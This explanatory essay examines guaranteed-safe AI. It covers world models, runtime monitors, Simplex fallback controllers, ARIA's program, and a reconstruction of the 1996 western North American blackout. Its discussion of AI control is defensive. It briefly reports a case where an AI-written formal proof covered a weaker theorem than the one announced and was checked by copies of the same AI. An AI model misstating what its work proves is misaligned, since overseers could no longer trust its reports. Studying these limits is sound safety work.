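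The reply works for pathogens that biologists already know. A computer can compare an order with a list of forbidden sequences, and engineers can prove that it does so correctly. But the guarantee covers only what is on the list, so a pathogen that nobody has described would pass the check. The synthesizer could instead make only sequences that experts are reasonably sure are safe. That would stop many unknown pathogens, but it would also stop much legitimate research. The town's battery involved the same trade-off, since charging it at 2 MW made it safer but less useful.

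Omohundro also disputes Dickson's premise that the sciences lack complete rules. He says that fundamental physics already describes everything people ordinarily encounter, and that engineers have formal models of fluids, materials and circuits based on it. Other readers doubted that these models follow from the physics closely enough for a proof. One observed that engineers use different approximations for each application, take many of them from experiments rather than deeper laws, and overbuild their products to suppress effects they cannot model. Another defended the physics, arguing that physicists usually know what their simplifications leave out, but said he probably agreed about formal verification. This argument hardly matters for the town, because the fundamental physics there is not in doubt and can't be used to predict how many residents will buy electric cars.

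Omohundro's better argument is that engineers can design systems so that proofs about them are possible. No program can determine, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. But programmers need proofs only about the software they write, and they can write it in a way that allows those proofs. Omohundro wants the same approach for hardware and infrastructure.

A commenter who likes software of this kind described where he thinks the approach reaches its limit. A programmer can prove that some code never runs two motors in opposite directions at the same time. It is much harder to prove that the code will never send a series of ordinary requests that triggers an unknown bug in an old database server somewhere on the internet. That proof would need a model of every system the program might reach, including the faults their owners have not found. Similarly, the town could buy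 a battery whose behavior engineers can prove, but that battery would still share a grid with thousands of others that other people chose.

Dickson's last objection is that a valid proof about a machine does not establish that the machine delivered is the one the proof describes. Someone who buys a synthesizer with such a proof must still confirm that the wiring is the same and that there are no manufacturing defects or hidden backdoors. Users of a chatbot on a distant server cannot check at all. He therefore expects any such guarantee to need intensive and continuous physical inspection. The proponents now treat this as an open problem. Ammann writes in the 2026 program thesis that people who did not produce a proof need good reason to believe it concerns the system in question. Grid engineers already do a modest version of this work during model verification, by checking documents and settings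 without taking the plant apart.

### Guarantees with their assumptions listed

Manheim (2024), in *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars [Modulo Assumptions]*, argues that a proof about a physical system can be useful if its assumptions are stated, which is what "modulo assumptions" means. This is a smaller claim than either side makes, and he does not argue that guaranteed-safe AI solves AI safety in general.

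His car has three layers. The bottom layer is a small operating-system core whose code provably never deadlocks or overruns its memory. The middle layer is a set of sensors whose failure rates engineers establish by conventional reliability analysis. The top layer is a set of driving rules that Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) developed at the company Mobileye and set out in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. A neural network may do the driving, but simpler code, which has its own proof, blocks any command that breaks the rules.

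One of the rules shows what such a proof depends on. The car must always be able to stay at least 50 centimeters from a pedestrian, even if it accelerates for a short reaction time before it brakes. For someone standing straight ahead, high-school physics gives the distance it needs:

distance ≥ vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b + 0.5

Here v is the car's speed, ρ the reaction time, a the acceleration during that time and b the braking deceleration, in meters and seconds. At 10 meters per second (36 kilometers per hour), with a reaction time of half a second and an acceleration of 2 meters per second squared, a car that can brake at 6 meters per second squared needs about 16 meters to stop. On ice, where b might be 1.5, it needs about 46 meters. If its designers assumed a dry road, the car will keep only 16 meters away on ice and will hit the pedestrian while following the proven rule.

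A commenter on Manheim's post raised slippery roads, misread road layouts and people who step out unexpectedly. Manheim replied that engineers already handle braking and road conditions with ordinary safety analysis. He accepted that he had not discussed pedestrians, and he corrected a claim that was too strong. He had written that cars following the rules would "have" accidents only if their sensors were wrong. He changed "have" to "cause" and added further conditions, such as no pedestrians jumping into the road and no lightning strikes. Readers could find the gaps quickly because he had written his assumptions down, but even a careful author with a well-studied example had left gaps.

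The change from "have" to "cause" also makes the car example less applicable to the grid. Drivers share the road with others, so society can reasonably require only that a car drive responsibly. Customers in a blackout care much less about whose fault it was. N-1 security therefore requires the grid to survive the loss of an element whatever the cause, so a guarantee for the grid has to cover events that a guarantee for the car can exclude as someone else's fault.

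The machine-learning researcher Tom Dietterich raised a broader objection. Engineers know how to handle ordinary randomness, such as noise in a sensor they have tested, but they cannot guarantee that a system will recognize something unlike anything in its training data. For example, companies keep selling new kinds of scooters, whose riders move in new ways. Dietterich concluded that nobody can prove safety in an open world. Manheim agreed in general but held that this does not prevent the narrower proof. Dietterich then proposed the phrase "provable safety modulo assumptions" and suggested measuring progress by how far researchers reduce the assumptions. Manheim liked the idea and renamed his post.

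The measure is sensible for the assumptions on the list. For instance, a better brake sensor could replace a fixed value of b with a measured one. But researchers cannot count assumptions they have not noticed, and a list may shrink because they have stopped looking for new ones.

### Whether anyone can show that a model is true

Earth scientists had a similar dispute three decades earlier, when US authorities wanted computer models to show that a proposed nuclear waste site at Yucca Mountain would be safe. Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) argued in *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences* that nobody can verify a numerical model of a natural system. By "verify" they mean establish that the model is true, which is a stricter standard than model verification on the grid and differs from formal verification.

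The paper's argument depends on the difference between closed and open systems. A mathematical proof is closed because its author stipulates what the symbols mean and no outside event can affect it. A groundwater model is open because geologists know its inputs only in part, its equations average over details smaller than the model's grid cells, and the measurements themselves depend on assumptions about instruments and rocks. The paper therefore accepts that an algorithm inside a model can be formally verified, but denies that such a proof also applies to the aquifer.

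A model can match the measurements and still be wrong. If the model predicts that the meter will read 45 MW and it does, concluding that the model is right is a logical fallacy, because other models may predict the same reading. Errors can also cancel. Suppose the town's real demand is 55 MW and the battery supplies 10 MW, but the engineers' model has 50 MW of demand and 5 MW from the battery. Both versions put 45 MW on the line, so the model matches the meter every evening. If the battery disconnects, the model predicts 50 MW, which is just within the limit, but the line actually carries 55 MW.

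A poor match is informative, but it often doesn't show which part of the model is wrong. Modelers then adjust uncertain values until the results fit, and adjust them again when new data arrive. Oreskes and colleagues call the result "forced empirical adequacy". They cite a review of five studies that compared the forecasts of earlier groundwater models with what had happened. None of the models had predicted accurately, usually because the modelers had misunderstood the system or had not anticipated how conditions would change. Five studies is a small sample, and grid engineers can compare models with measurements far more often than hydrologists can. But both causes of failure also appear in the town, where the engineers misunderstood the battery and did not foresee the cars.

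Rykiel (1996), in *Testing ecological models*, found that some modelers considered validation essential while others considered it impossible. They disagreed partly about what "validation" meant. Model validation as NERC defines it doesn't require claiming that the model is true, so Oreskes and colleagues give no reason to abandon the practice. They would object to treating a passed comparison as proof that the model is true.

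### Certainty and probability

This argument would defeat guaranteed-safe AI if the approach required certainty about the physical world, but its proponents usually ask for less. Tegmark, in his talk *Provably Safe AI*, called for a ban on artificial general intelligence that lacks at least quantitative safety bounds, and compared the ban with the rules for selling drugs. Oreskes and colleagues leave room for such bounds, since they describe confirmation as a matter of degree and accept that observations can make a model more probable, especially if they are numerous and varied.

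Another reply, which they do not consider, is that a conservative world model needs only to be accurate in Ammann's sense. Their examples are mostly models that predict particular values, and a wide range is far more likely to be right than a single figure.

A probabilistic guarantee still needs a number for the chance that the model is wrong, and the logical argument becomes a practical one when engineers try to obtain it. Suppose they compare the model with the meter every five minutes and find it right n times in a row. If the chance of an error at each comparison were e, and the comparisons were independent, such a run would have a probability of (1 − e)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives the largest e that remains plausible at the usual 95 percent confidence level:

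(1 − e)ⁿ = 0.05, so e ≈ 3/n

| Chance of error to rule out (e) | Comparisons needed without an error | Time at one every five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 3,000 | 10 days |
| 0.0001 | 30,000 | 3½ months |
| 0.00001 | 300,000 | 3 years |
| 0.0000001 | 30,000,000 | 285 years |

The last row gives the accuracy needed to meet a limit of one chance in ten thousand over 1,000 steps. Even the shorter times are optimistic, because demand at 6:05 is nearly the same as at 6:00, so the second reading adds little evidence, and three years of data from calm evenings do not show how the battery responds to a deep dip in voltage. The calculation also assumes that the future will resemble the past, which is not guaranteed in an open system.

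Engineers can do better than this if they understand why the model works. They could test the battery in a laboratory with artificial voltage dips and learn in an afternoon what could take years to learn from the line. Their value for e will then combine test results with judgment about what the tests left out. That value can be a good basis for a decision, but it is still closer to what Dickson calls an estimate, and the proof cannot make it more certain.

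Tegmark's comparison with drugs supports a similar conclusion. Drug companies get their safety figures mainly from trials on people, not from proofs about a model of the body. The figures are useful because regulators can see how many people took the drug and what happened to them. A safety bound for an AI system would need a comparable empirical record for its world model.

### AI-written proofs and where trust now rests

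Until recently, the work of writing proofs was itself an obstacle to guaranteed-safe AI, but that has changed quickly. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem that Leslie Valiant posed in 1979. The result implies that no procedure of additions and multiplications can efficiently compute certain polynomials that are easy to write down. *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic's proof takes up 70 pages in ordinary mathematics and about 73,000 lines across 324 files in its formal version.

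That version is written for Lean, a program that checks whether each step of a proof follows from the previous ones. Readers therefore do not have to trust the AI that found the argument, as Dalrymple and colleagues envisaged for safety certificates. But Lean checks only the theorem it receives. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 points out in *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026) that Lean does not check whether this theorem matches the one in the paper, so it would miss a dropped condition or a changed definition.

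This can happen in practice. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both announced that their models had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how slowly any program must solve certain logic puzzles. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's machine-checked proof covers a weaker theorem than the one the company announced. According to Anthropic's paper, AI models, not a mechanical check, compared its formal proof with the printed one.

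Mathematicians can resolve such a discrepancy by reading, because the intended theorem is also on paper and the formal statement and its definitions are usually much shorter than the proof. A world model has to be compared with the physical system instead. An expert could confirm that the formal version of "The battery does exactly what the AI system orders" expresses that sentence perfectly, but only observing the battery's behavior can show that the sentence is false.

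The limited evidence on AI-written models also supports this view. In the study of formal game models mentioned earlier, most first attempts passed the mechanical audit but did not match the reference exactly. Some of those differences may have been harmless, and newer AI systems may do better. But the researchers could count the mismatches only because games have written rules and someone had prepared a correct version. No such reference exists for a town's future demand. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves name predictive accuracy as one of the main challenges for world models that AI systems write as programs.

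Dickson expected AI to help more with proofs than with models, and so far he has been right. He also argued that AI at the level of human experts would not transform modeling, because experts had already spent millions of hours on it. That argument looks weaker now that AI systems have solved Valiant's problem, which specialists had worked on for 47 years. Still, an AI system searching for a proof can test each attempt against a checker within moments, while one writing a world model has to wait for measurements, and some of the important ones come only from rare events.

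In her thesis, Ammann draws a similar conclusion from the growth in automated proof. As proving scales up, she writes, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people then need to understand and audit with care. Her program is funding tools to help them, including some that search for counterexamples and hidden assumptions. Its early focus on cybersecurity fits this conclusion, because much of the environment there is software that engineers can inspect. For scientific models of subjects such as climate and epidemics, she suggests that verification may have to aim at consistency instead of correctness. Oreskes and colleagues could accept that aim, since they deny only that consistency shows a model is true.

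### Where the positions part

Both sides agree that a proof is conditional on its world model. They first disagree about whether anyone can defensibly quantify what the model leaves out. Proponents include that number in the guarantee, whereas Dickson regards any such number as an estimate and would not call the result a guarantee. A long record of predictions and outcomes could narrow this disagreement, and power grids are among the few systems that have one.

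They also disagree about how much of the world a useful guarantee must cover. Manheim and Omohundro focus on things engineers design, such as cars, chips and software. Dickson replies that the most serious threats involve people and other living organisms, which nobody designed with proofs in mind. The grid falls between these cases, because engineers designed nearly all its equipment but no single organization controls or fully knows the whole system.

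If AI makes good models as easy to produce as it has made proofs, the critics' case will be much weaker, although someone will still have to collect the measurements. Even with a better model before deployment, Dietterich would want safety work to continue afterward. He recommends the work of the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who treats safety as something that people have to maintain by monitoring a system, investigating near misses and updating the design. He warns that the biggest threat to this maintenance is often a budget cut or the departure of the staff who do it.

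## The case for checking the model while the system runs

A machine can do some of the upkeep that Dietterich recommends. Some researchers accept that a world model may turn out to be wrong, and want every proof to come with a runtime monitor, a component that checks during operation whether observations still agree with the model used in the proof. When the monitor raises an alarm, a fallback controller that is simpler than the AI system and already trusted takes over. The town could compare the flow its model predicts with the meter reading on the line, and switch to a safe way of running the battery when the two disagree.

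### How ModelPlex derives a monitor from a proof

Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, worked out how to derive a monitor from the verified model. They assume that every model deviates from the real world, and say that once the real system stops fitting the model, "all bets are off". Their running example is a water tank that must never overflow. A controller measures the water level x at least once every ε seconds and chooses a flow f into or out of the tank. In the model, the level changes at exactly the chosen rate, and the controller never chooses an inflow that could take the level above the maximum m before it next runs.

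The proof that the tank is safe has the form

φ → [α\*] ψ

It means that if the tank starts in a permitted state φ, every run of the model α\* ends in a safe state ψ. An alarm that sounds when ψ is false would be useless, because the tank would already have overflowed. Mitsch and Platzer instead ask after each measurement whether the model could have produced the change since the previous one:

⟨α\*⟩ (the state is the one just measured)

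The angle brackets mean that at least one run of the model ends this way. Nobody can evaluate this formula quickly during operation, since it contains a loop, free choices and a differential equation. A theorem prover therefore simplifies it in advance. It replaces the loop with a single control cycle, solves the equation for the water level, and eliminates variables until only arithmetic remains. It drops any part that it can prove for all readings. The parts that it cannot prove in advance become the monitor:

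−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε,  x⁺ = x + f·t,  x ≥ 0,  x⁺ ≥ 0,  0 ≤ t ≤ ε

Here x is the earlier level, x⁺ the new one and t the time between them. Suppose the tank holds at most 10 liters, it now contains 6, and the controller runs every 2 seconds. The controller may order an inflow of up to 2 liters per second. It orders 1.5, so the next reading should be 9 liters. If the reading is 9.4, the tank has not overflowed, but the monitor's check fails because something is adding 0.2 liters per second that the model leaves out. The alarm matters because the proof would next permit an inflow of 0.3 liters per second, which together with the unexplained 0.2 would raise the level to 10.4 liters. Draining the tank at 1 liter per second instead would lower the level to 7.8, even with the unexplained inflow.

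Real readings would almost never satisfy an exact equation, because sensors are noisy and clocks drift. The model therefore has to allow for ordinary errors, and the proof has to hold despite them. The resulting checks are small. Mitsch and Platzer's software derived monitors of the controller's commands for models of cruise control, speed limits and a robot avoiding obstacles, taking less than half a minute for each model. The longest monitor had 163 arithmetic and logical operations.

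### What follows when a monitor passes or fails

ModelPlex produces three kinds of monitor, each with its own theorem.

| Monitor | What it checks | What follows if it passes |
|---|---|---|
| Model monitor | Whether the model can explain the change since the last reading | The present state is safe, provided that the system started in a permitted state and every earlier check passed |
| Controller monitor | Whether the verified controller could have given this command | The proof covers the command |
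| Prediction monitor | Whether a deviation within a stated bound could make the system unsafe before the next check | The system stays safe until then, if the deviation stays within the bound |

When the model monitor's check fails, the system may still be safe, but the proof no longer applies to it. If the prediction monitor's check passed one cycle earlier and the deviation stayed within the assumed bound, the system is still safe at the moment of the alarm, and a fail-safe action can begin. Without a bound, the model monitor still correctly detects deviations at each reading, but Mitsch and Platzer promise only the earliest possible attempt to limit the damage, because no controller can guarantee safety if reality may be arbitrarily far from the model.

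They simulated a tank with a maximum level of 1 and a controller that ran every 2 seconds. At 4 seconds the controller monitor detected an unsafe command and replaced it. From 12 to 14 seconds an unexpected inflow of 0.05 per second raised the water by a tenth of the maximum level. The controller monitor did not detect this because the commands were correct, but the model monitor did at the next reading, and draining the tank kept it safe. They note that this worked because the disturbance was small. A larger one could have caused an overflow between readings, which the prediction monitor is meant to prevent. They report a prediction monitor only for the water tank, not for their other case studies.

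*VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) extended the method to the program that runs on the machine and tested it on ordinary robot hardware. Given its chain of proofs, only whether the physical environment behaves as modeled remains to be checked during operation.

### Simplex and the fallback controller

The arrangement of main controller, runtime monitor and fallback controller is older than ModelPlex and is usually called Simplex. Crenshaw (2008) traces it to Lui Sha's 2001 paper "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Engineers first used Simplex to try out new controllers on safety-critical equipment and to upgrade controllers without stopping it, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), which applies Simplex to systems based on deep learning.

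The main controller can be as complicated as its designers like and needs no proof. The fallback controller has a proof but usually performs worse. The monitor lets the main controller act while it is safe to do so and switches to the fallback when it is not. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes a version in which the monitor also switches back once the system is stable.

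Runtime checking suits AI because nobody has to understand the main controller. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) proves a limit on the risk of carrying out an unsafe proposal, and the limit stays the same even if someone replaces the AI with a hostile one partway through. The theorem requires that no command can bypass the check, that the check's errors have a known bound, and that the designers have certified the fallback beforehand. The guarantee therefore depends on what the designers know about the world, even though it doesn't require trusting the AI.

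Mitsch and Platzer argue that Simplex and similar methods share a weakness: they monitor the controller and assume that the rest of the system matches its model. A Simplex monitor would have approved every order in the town's first failure, because the AI system never ordered more than 10 MW of charging and the error was in the demand.

### A car with weaker brakes than its model

Manheim's car failed on ice because its proof assumed a dry road. Suppose a similar car is traveling at 20 meters per second (72 kilometers per hour), and in its model full braking always slows it by 6 to 9 meters per second every second. If we ignore any delay in the brakes, the car needs at most 20²/(2 × 6), or about 33 meters, to stop, so the proof allows it to start braking as late as 34 meters from a stationary obstacle.

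The monitor reads the speed every tenth of a second. Under full braking the speed should fall by 0.6 to 0.9 meters per second between readings, and the monitor allows another 0.1 either way for sensor error. On wet leaves the car slows at only 3 meters per second squared, so the first reading shows a drop of 0.3 meters per second, and the monitor raises the alarm a tenth of a second after braking begins. But the car needs 67 meters to stop and has fewer than 34, and its fallback controller uses the same brakes. The car hits the obstacle at about 14 meters per second (50 kilometers per hour).

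An alarm a kilometer earlier would have prevented the crash, because the fallback controller could have slowed the car to 14 meters per second, from which it can stop within 34 meters even on leaves. However, ordinary driving might not have triggered that alarm. If the car brakes gently, at 2 meters per second squared, it slows by the expected amount on either surface. The car can only find out that the road cannot support braking at 6 meters per second squared by braking harder than the road allows.

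The designers could add a prediction monitor that allows for braking as weak as 3. The car would then start braking 67 meters from every obstacle, even on dry roads, and would stop in time on the leaves. On ice, where braking might be 1.5, it would need 133 meters and would still crash. The limit of 3 is itself an assumption about the world, so someone still has to justify it with evidence.

### Estimating whether an assumption still holds

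No instrument in a car can measure the friction of the road ahead, and many other assumptions are just as hard to check directly. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, therefore estimate the probability that each assumption holds. They first verify the system under explicit assumptions. Then they build a monitor for each assumption and adjust its output using recorded data, so that assumptions given 80 percent confidence hold about 80 percent of the time. Finally, they combine the confidences. In the simplest case they multiply them, so confidences of 0.9 and 0.8 in two independent assumptions give a confidence of 0.72 that the proof applies.

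They tried this on two simulated systems controlled by neural networks: a weak car that has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, and an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline. The proof for the car assumed the gentler of two possible hills and a suitable combination of starting position and sensor errors. There was a one-in-three chance that one of the underwater vehicle's fins would jam.

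| | Car | Underwater vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated runs | 2,002 | 194 |
| Score of the monitor for starting conditions or position | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Score of the monitor for the model of motion | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Score of the two multiplied together | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Chance of staying safe when an assumption failed | 18% | 6% |

The score is the chance that a monitor assigns higher confidence to a randomly chosen safe case than to a randomly chosen unsafe one, so random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect monitor would score 1. The last row is encouraging because an alarm about an assumption is of little use if the system usually stays safe anyway.

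But the confidence figures were often too high. In the worst range, the combined monitor for the car overstated the chance of safety by about 18 percentage points, which is far larger than a safety limit of one chance in ten thousand. Ruchkin and colleagues then tuned the individual monitors to be more cautious, but the error barely changed because one monitor became more overconfident in the cases where it was most certain. They suggest using such monitors for early warning, not to make the final decision about safety.

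### Checking how much behavior a model covers

A monitor also needs a range outside which it raises the alarm. If the range is too narrow, false alarms will keep handing control to the fallback, and if it is too wide, the monitor will miss real changes. Matthias Althoff's group at the Technical University of Munich has developed a way to set the range from measurements. The model predicts a set of possible outcomes for each moment, and it is "reachset-conformant" if that set always contains everything the real system can do. A safety proof about such a model also holds for the real system. But *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024) acknowledges that engineers can check this property only for the finite number of measurements they have and cannot prove it in general.

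In *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Lützow, Urbano and colleagues (2026) applied the method to a real car brake on a test bench. They recorded eight stops from the equivalent of 100 kilometers per hour, with the brake cold or hot, dry or wet, and in one case corroded. They chose the smallest allowances for error that made the model cover six of the stops, and the model also covered the two they had held back.

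Next they doubled one setting in the software that controls brake pressure, leaving the brake and its equations unchanged. In a new test the pressure rose faster than before, and between 0.2 and 0.4 seconds the old model no longer covered it. To cover the new test, they had to increase the allowance for error in the braking torque to 2.7 times its previous size. A software update to the town's battery could make its model wrong in the same way.

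They also give a formula for how far such a model can be trusted. If engineers fit p parameters to n tests, the expected chance that the model covers a new test is at least

1 − p/(n + 1)

With six allowances and six tests, this is only 14 percent. Reaching 99 percent would take 599 tests. Lützow and colleagues say that eight tests are too few for a useful guarantee. The formula also requires the new test to come from the same mix of conditions as the old ones, so it stops applying when someone changes the software. Engineers can widen the allowances at once as a precaution, but they have no statistical guarantee until they collect enough new measurements.

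### ARIA turns to software

The UK's program on guaranteed-safe AI, which might have been expected to produce evidence on physical systems like these, has changed direction. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), a November interview, Dalrymple said that every leading AI model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. The program had been about to choose a team to develop specialized AI for its safety tools. He now thought general-purpose models would soon have many of the necessary abilities, and that he would probably have rejected every applicant. ARIA stopped the selection and decided to broaden the tools. His leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall, partly because power grids and water systems now use the internet to send data they once sent over dedicated wires.

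Ammann, who succeeded him as program director, writes in her May 2026 thesis that the program moved £18 million from adapting AI models to building tools, and made cybersecurity its initial focus. She says it did so partly because governments had become less likely to agree soon that powerful AI should operate only behind verified "gatekeepers". ARIA's program page lists £22 million for eight cybersecurity projects. ARIA also canceled a planned second round of funding for applications that control physical systems, but first-round projects will run to completion.

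The thesis still includes runtime monitoring in two places. Ammann lists it among the tools that should help people oversee AI, as an additional layer of defense that checks observations against the model of the environment. She also describes control systems with a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup controller, and a certificate for the behavior of all three together. In this design, known as Simplex, the certificate would have to cover the switch between controllers as well as the controllers.

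ARIA's grid project SAGEflex was meant to bring some of this to electric vehicles, heat pumps and home batteries. PSAL Oxford planned a series of increasingly difficult test problems and a software platform for training many AI agents to coordinate such devices. It then planned to extend the platform to ARIA's gatekeeper method and to learn what grid users would need from it. The project lists two published results from 2026: a training method for coordinating large numbers of devices within the limits of the network, and a demonstration that AI data centers could help stabilize grid frequency by adjusting their power use. It lists none yet on the gatekeeper method, so SAGEflex has not yet shown whether a monitor and fallback can protect a grid from an error in its model.

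### Whether the alarm comes in time

*Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026) distinguishes safe states from states in which the fallback can still keep the system safe. The car 34 meters from the obstacle was safe because it had not hit anything, but the fallback could no longer prevent a crash. An alarm that first sounds in such a state is "late by construction", so designers must set it to go off while the fallback can still work. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) notes that this depends on how well they have described the region from which the fallback can recover. They usually describe that region with a model, which may itself contain errors.

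The town's growing demand passes this test. The model allows for 40 MW, and demand rose over several winters, so an alarm at 38 MW would have given the engineers plenty of time to revise the figure. The battery's disconnection doesn't pass, because every reading agrees with the model until the battery drops out, and the first one that contradicts it is the overload itself. A line can carry a modest overload for a while before it overheats, which may leave time to respond, but a whole grid can collapse much faster. In April 2025, Spain and Portugal lost power within about half a minute.

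### Whether a safe fallback exists

Unlike a car, which can usually pull over, or a water tank, which can drain, a power grid has no safe state to fall back to, because switching it off is the harm its operators want to prevent. When the battery disconnects, a fallback controller that only gives the battery different orders can do nothing. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* makes the general point that a fallback needs more control over the system than the controller it replaces, or it cannot undo what that controller did. For the town, the fallback would need authority to cut off 5 MW of customers. Doing so would bring the line within its safety specification but leave part of the town without power.

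The fallback must also be safe when the model is wrong. In ModelPlex, the fail-safe action comes from the same verified model as the monitor, so an alarm casts doubt on the proof for both unless the deviation stays within the assumed bound. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, similarly warns that one faulty sensor or model can disable several safeguards at once. Some current systems have a weaker fallback. *AutoAgent0* (2026), a design for automated driving, brakes cautiously when it finds no maneuver that passes its checks, and acknowledges that this braking has less assurance than a checked maneuver. A simple relay on the town's line is a better fallback in this respect, because it would protect the line even if everything the engineers believed about the battery were false.

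### What the monitor can measure

A monitor compares the model with readings, so it can miss an error that does not affect those readings. In the earlier example, where two errors canceled out, a second meter at the battery would have exposed both on the first night.

No additional meter would have exposed the setting that makes the battery disconnect, because most of the time the setting has no effect to measure. The jammed fin in the underwater experiment was similar, since it mattered only when the vehicle had to turn. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends specifying, for each assumption, which signal will test it, what reading counts as a failure, and how quickly someone or something must respond. The town's engineers could do this for demand, but ordinary evenings provide no signal that would test the battery setting. That evidence would have to come from a laboratory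 test or from replaying a recorded voltage dip through the model.

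## What blackout investigations found wrong with grid models

After a large blackout, engineers can replay the event in a model of the whole grid. They give the model the same starting conditions and failures, then compare the simulation with what instruments recorded. The comparison shows what the model left out, which is evidence about whether anyone can set a defensible limit on such omissions in advance.

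A parameter error is a wrong number in a model whose equations are right, like the town's limit of 40 MW on demand. A structural error is a missing equation, variable or connection between two parts, so no choice of numbers makes the model behave like the real system. The town's model had no variable for voltage, so it could not represent a battery that disconnects in a voltage dip. Ranges and error bounds deal well with parameter errors, but the critics' case depends mostly on structural ones.

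### Western North America, August 10, 1996

On August 10, 1996, the grid of western North America broke into four islands, and 7.49 million customers lost 30,390 MW of supply. Kosterev, Taylor and Mittelstadt (1999), engineers at the Bonneville Power Administration (BPA), reconstructed the event in *Model Validation for the August 10,1996 WSCC System Outage*. BPA is a federal agency that runs much of the high-voltage network in the Pacific Northwest.

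Large amounts of power were flowing south from Canada and the upper Columbia River to California, and two major lines and a transformer were already out of service. At 15:42:37 a 500-kilovolt (kV) line carrying 1,300 MW sagged close to a tree and short-circuited. Its power shifted to other lines, loading some of them to as much as 115 percent of their thermal rating, and voltages along the lower Columbia fell. About five minutes later two smaller lines failed. At almost the same time, protection equipment at the McNary dam malfunctioned and began to disconnect thirteen generators one after another.

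This set the region's generators swinging against one another about once every four seconds. The swings stayed about the same size for roughly half a minute, then two automatic systems made them worse. Automatic generation control, which adjusts selected power plants over tens of seconds to restore the frequency and the scheduled exchange with neighbors, raised output, mostly on the upper Columbia. This put more load on lines that were already strained. The second system was the control system of the Pacific DC Intertie, a direct-current line from Oregon to Los Angeles. The line had been carrying constant power, but as the voltage at its northern end fell, its controls began shifting between modes and its power started to swing too. The lines to California disconnected at 15:48:52, 75 seconds after the first McNary generator.

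Kosterev and colleagues first simulated this sequence with the standard dynamic model of the Western Systems Coordinating Council (WSCC), the association of the region's utilities, which had assembled it from data that each utility supplied. They set four criteria. The simulation had to reproduce

1. the frequency and damping of the swings, and how both changed as the disturbance went on;
2. the DC line's change from constant to swinging power;
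3. the average course of voltages, line flows and frequency;
4. the timing of the swings in different parts of the grid relative to one another.

The standard model's simulation differed greatly from the recordings. In the simulation, the swings soon faded, voltages did not decay, and the DC line carried constant power throughout. The frequency dipped only 60 percent as far as it had in the recordings.

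The power flows at the start of the simulation were accurate, because the engineers had taken them from control-room data. They had also given the model the exact sequence of failures. A longer list of contingencies would not have helped, because the model would have shown a stable grid even if someone had simulated this sequence a day earlier.

### Five changes to the model

Kosterev and colleagues then changed five parts of the model. The last column of the table is an inference from their descriptions.

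| Part of the grid | Standard model | Corrected model | Would wider ranges have covered the error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pacific DC Intertie | Two terminals with simple current regulators | Four terminals and several layers of controls | No, because the shift between modes was not in the equations |
| Automatic generation control | Absent | Included at three large hydroelectric plants | No |
| Large steam turbines | Governors raise output as soon as frequency falls | No immediate increase | Yes, if the range had included no response at all |
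| Voltage control on the lower Columbia | Left out slower plant-wide controls and limits on generators | Included them | In part |
| Loads in the Northwest and Canada | Constant current | A mixture of motors and other loads | In part, because a motor's speed also changes over time |

With these changes, the simulation met all four criteria. The next table compares the frequency and damping of the actual voltage swings at Malin, a substation near the Oregon–California border, with those in the corrected simulation.

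| Stage | Recorded | Simulated after the changes |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the swings | 0.266 Hz, 0% | 0.247 Hz, 0% |
| After automatic generation control raised output | 0.242 Hz, −2.66% | 0.237 Hz, −2.62% |
| Just before the grid broke up | 0.217 Hz, −7.62% | 0.208 Hz, −6.35% |

The percentages are damping ratios. If swings have frequency f and a small damping ratio ζ, then over t seconds their size changes by a factor of about

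e^(−2πfζt)

Swings with a positive ratio shrink. At 0.242 Hz and +5 percent, for example, they would halve in about 9 seconds. With a negative ratio they grow, and the time they take to double is

ln 2 / (2πf × |ζ|)

At 0.242 Hz and −2.66 percent damping, the doubling time is 0.693 / (2π × 0.242 × 0.0266), or about 17 seconds. At 0.217 Hz and −7.62 percent, it is about 7 seconds, and each swing is about 60 percent larger than the one before. In the corrected simulation, the doubling time in the last stage is a little over 8 seconds, so even this good match slightly underestimated how fast the oscillations grew.

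After the first four changes, the simulated swings still had more damping than the real ones, so Kosterev and colleagues changed the load model to get this match. The change was reasonable for a summer Saturday, when air conditioners and irrigation pumps were running, but nobody had counted the motors. The new load model therefore has weaker support than the new model of the DC line, which represents controls that engineers could examine.

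### Why wider ranges would not have been enough

If an engineer in July 1996 had let every number in the standard model vary by 50 percent, some variants would have had weaker governors or heavier loads. But automatic generation control would not have raised the output of the Columbia plants in any of them, because the model had no such control. Similarly, no setting of the model's simple regulators for the DC line would have added the function that transferred control from one end of the line to the other.

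Some combination of numbers might still have produced growing swings for a different reason, and a verifier searching for the worst case might have found it. The verifier would then have given a correct warning with the wrong explanation. The explanation matters because Kosterev and colleagues wanted to reproduce the mechanism of the blackout so that engineers would reinforce the right equipment. BPA later improved the DC line's controls and arranged for faster switching of capacitors, which support the voltage. An engineer working from the wrong explanation might have spent the money elsewhere.

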